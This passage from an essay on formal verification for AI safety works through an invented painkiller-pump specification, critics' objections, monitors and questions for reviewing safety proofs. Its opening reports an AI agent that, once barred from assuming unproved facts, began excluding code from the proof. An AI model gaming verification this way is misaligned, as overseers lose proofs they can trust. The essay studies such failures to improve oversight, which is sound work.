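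Dalrymple told ARIA that proof checkers are harder for AI systems to cheat than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI system can change what the proof covers. After Philipp forbade an AI agent to assume facts it had failed to prove, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban all exclusions because some were legitimate, so a person had to check them.

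### A pump that never exceeds its hourly dose

Even a small system can have all three problems. In this invented example, an AI system writes the controller for a pump that gives a patient a painkiller. The specification says that in any one-hour period the pump may deliver at most 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

D(t) − D(t − 1) ≤ 0.1 × w, for every time t

Here D(t) is the number of milligrams the pump has delivered by hour t, and w is the weight in kilograms a nurse typed in. For a 70-kilogram patient, the limit is 7 milligrams. Within this limit, the controller tries to keep the patient's reported pain as low as possible. The developer has a machine-checked proof that the controller never exceeds the limit, but the specification leaves out at least three dangers.

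The drug can build up over several days. Suppose that the body removes 2% of the drug each hour and that more than 200 milligrams in the body is dangerous. If the pump delivers 7 milligrams every hour, the amount in the body after n hours is

350 × (1 − 0.98^n)

This is 134 milligrams after a day and more than 200 after 42 hours. A doctor who gave the maximum dose only occasionally might never notice the problem. The controller could reach the limit every hour, because more of the drug means less pain.

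The patient may also have a second pump. D includes only what the first pump delivers, so two pumps with the same drug could each satisfy the rule while the patient receives 14 milligrams an hour. The specification relies on an unstated assumption that the patient has no other source of the drug.

Finally, the weight may be wrong. If the nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, as 44, the limit becomes 4.4 milligrams instead of 2.

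Nobody has tested who would notice these omissions. The table gives estimates based on what each kind of reviewer is likely to know.

| Omission | Lay reader | Clinician | Specification test | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up over days | Possibly, since many medicines have a daily limit | Very likely | Only if someone tests several days and knows what amount is dangerous | Very likely |
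| Second pump | Unlikely | Likely, especially a nurse who sets up pumps | No, if the model contains only one pump | Likely, if asked about other sources of the drug |
| Wrong weight | Possibly | Likely | In part: it can show that the rule accepts a weight of 700 kilograms, but 44 looks normal | Likely, but it cannot know the child's real weight |

Clinicians are best at spotting a pump's dangers but may not be able to read its formal specification. An accurate plain-English version would help. Clinicians also have to ask what the pump could do in the worst case, instead of checking that a normal treatment looks right.

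Tests are better at finding errors within the formula. Suppose the specification limited the dose in each clock hour, such as from one o'clock to two. The pump could then give 7 milligrams just before two and another 7 just after. Readers could easily miss this, but a tool that searched for the largest dose in any ten minutes would find it. Searching for the simplest program that satisfies the specification would expose another gap, because a pump that delivers nothing never exceeds the limit.

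An AI auditor could apply knowledge of both pharmacology and formal logic, and AI audits have found errors in formal statements that experts had already reviewed. Its main disadvantage here is a lack of local knowledge. It may not know whether this hospital ever connects two pumps to one patient, or whether its scales show pounds. It might also list 50 possible dangers, leaving a clinician to decide which ones matter.

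Repairing the specification can introduce new assumptions. To prevent the drug from building up, the developer could require the calculated amount in the body to stay at or below 200 milligrams. If the body removes 2% of the drug an hour, the pump can deliver a steady 4 milligrams an hour within that limit. But if a patient has failing kidneys and their body removes only 1% an hour, the same delivery rate would eventually lead to 400 milligrams. Reviewers therefore also have to check the assumed removal rate, and a logician is unlikely to know which patients it fits.

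### Critics and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and models, so they cannot provide strong guarantees about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

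Biology is harder still. Dickson describes a 2022 simulation of a single, very simple cell that covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body of some 36 trillion cells for years, starting from detailed measurements of that body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that some of the biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

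AI systems have become much better at writing proofs since Dickson's essay, but this doesn't supply missing facts about cells or patients, so this part of the criticism still stands. Supporters of the proposals have several replies.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with simpler tasks, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that this check does not require simulating a human body. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, which experts can compare with known pathogens. The developer could then claim only that the machine cannot make anything on the list, which would not include a dangerous new virus.

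Dickson accuses supporters of expecting to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that Dalrymple and colleagues allow guarantees that harm is unlikely. Such guarantees help with known uncertainties, such as how quickly patients' bodies clear the drug, but not with the danger from the second pump, because the probability is calculated from a model with only one pump.

Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For the painkiller, the developer could assume that the body removes only 0.5% of the drug an hour, which would limit a steady dose to 1 milligram an hour. A patient who removes 2% would then have 50 milligrams in the body, a quarter of the dangerous amount, and might still be in pain. Somebody also has to know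 that no patient removes less than 0.5% an hour.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticise specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. A tool could compare the hourly limit with the limit on the amount in the body and show a clinician a three-day treatment that only the hourly limit allows. The clinician could reject that treatment without reading either formula. This looks like one of the most promising uses of AI in review, because it replaces a task that people did badly in experiments with a judgement that clinicians make at work. Comparing candidates cannot expose an omission that they share.

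Using several AI auditors helps most when they miss different things, but the two AI systems that audited the Vero specifications found mostly the same defects. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in both, and the same could happen if one model writes a specification and audits it. A developer should therefore use models from different companies and give them different tasks, such as looking for ways to injure a patient without breaking the rules. Ammann lists how much AI can contribute as an open question, since it depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

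Ammann recommends a monitor that compares what happens in use with what the world model predicts and switches to a simpler, trusted controller if they differ. The proof can then cover a short period and show only that the simpler controller could still return the system to safety. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof depends on its assumptions, and a monitor can show when one of them fails.

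The best monitor for the pump would track the patient's condition. A sensor that stops the pump when breathing slows could protect against all three omissions, including the second pump, which the controller cannot detect. It would have to act early, because the body removes only 2% of the remaining drug each hour and takes about 34 hours to clear half. If a second pump is running, the alarm also has to bring a nurse. Monitoring is much less useful when the first sign of trouble is already irreversible, such as the release of a pathogen.

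### More proofs for the same readers

Several verification researchers now see the specification as the main human task. Ammann's thesis cites a 2026 paper by Lahiri whose title calls formalising people's intentions "a grand challenge for reliable coding". Philipp reports that FrodoKEM, one of the project's cryptographic programs, took about six hours of human supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. From this one comparison, Philipp estimates that supervising the agents takes 20 to 40 times less work than verifying by hand.

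Careful reading has not become easier at the same rate. Benjamin Pierce spent a week on seL4's main theorem, several times as long as Philipp spent supervising the FrodoKEM proof. (That proof covered only run-time errors, so its specification was much simpler.) If proofs become 20 times easier to produce and developers publish 20 times as many, the same readers will have a twentieth of the time for each specification. Better tools may make up for some of this, but a specification that is merely public will probably have fewer careful readers than seL4's, and perhaps none.

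People who do not read the specification may also overestimate what the proof covers. Murray and van Oorschot point out that non-experts often take "proved secure" to mean secure against every attack. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project's website explained why the proofs do not guarantee this. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy.

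### Questions to ask about a safety proof

Anyone who has to rely on such a claim, such as a regulator, a hospital or an insurer, can ask the developer how people reviewed the specification:

- **Who read the specification and its assumptions, and for how long?** The number of downloads or years online is a poor substitute for the number of people who studied it. Readers who work for the developer may also be reluctant to delay a release.
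- **What did the readers know?** For the pump, the group should include someone who treats patients, someone who sets up pumps and someone who can read the formula. The developer should say which kinds of expertise were missing.
- **What tools and materials did they have?** Reviewers can do more if they can run the specification on examples, change it and repeat the proof. They also need to see which parts of the system the proof excludes.
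- **What were they asked to do?** Asking reviewers to find a harmful action that the rules allow is likely to reveal more than asking whether the rules look correct.
- **What did they find?** A list of errors with examples is better evidence than a statement that experts approved the specification. If they found nothing, the developer should show that they could have found something.
- **What did the developer change, and who checked the changes?** A repair can add a new assumption, as the limit on the amount in the body did. The developer should also publish the objections it rejected, with reasons.
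- **What happens if an assumption fails in use?** Someone should be watching for this and have the authority to stop the system.

A developer can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting some in a copy of the specification. Suppose the reviewers find eight of ten planted errors and twelve real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80% of the real errors, so there are about 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total and about three remain. More may well remain, because the developer can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. An outsider with different expertise should therefore choose some of the errors to plant.

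The pump's developer might tell a hospital: "Two nurses, a pharmacist and a pump engineer each spent three days trying to design a fatal treatment that our rules allow. They found four. We changed the rules, repeated the proof and asked a different group to try again. The proof still assumes that the patient has no other source of the drug, so a nurse must check this before starting the pump." The hospital could act on this statement because it would know which danger remains and who has to prevent it. It would learn less from "The specification has been public for two years and nobody has reported an error," which doesn't show that anyone has read the specification.
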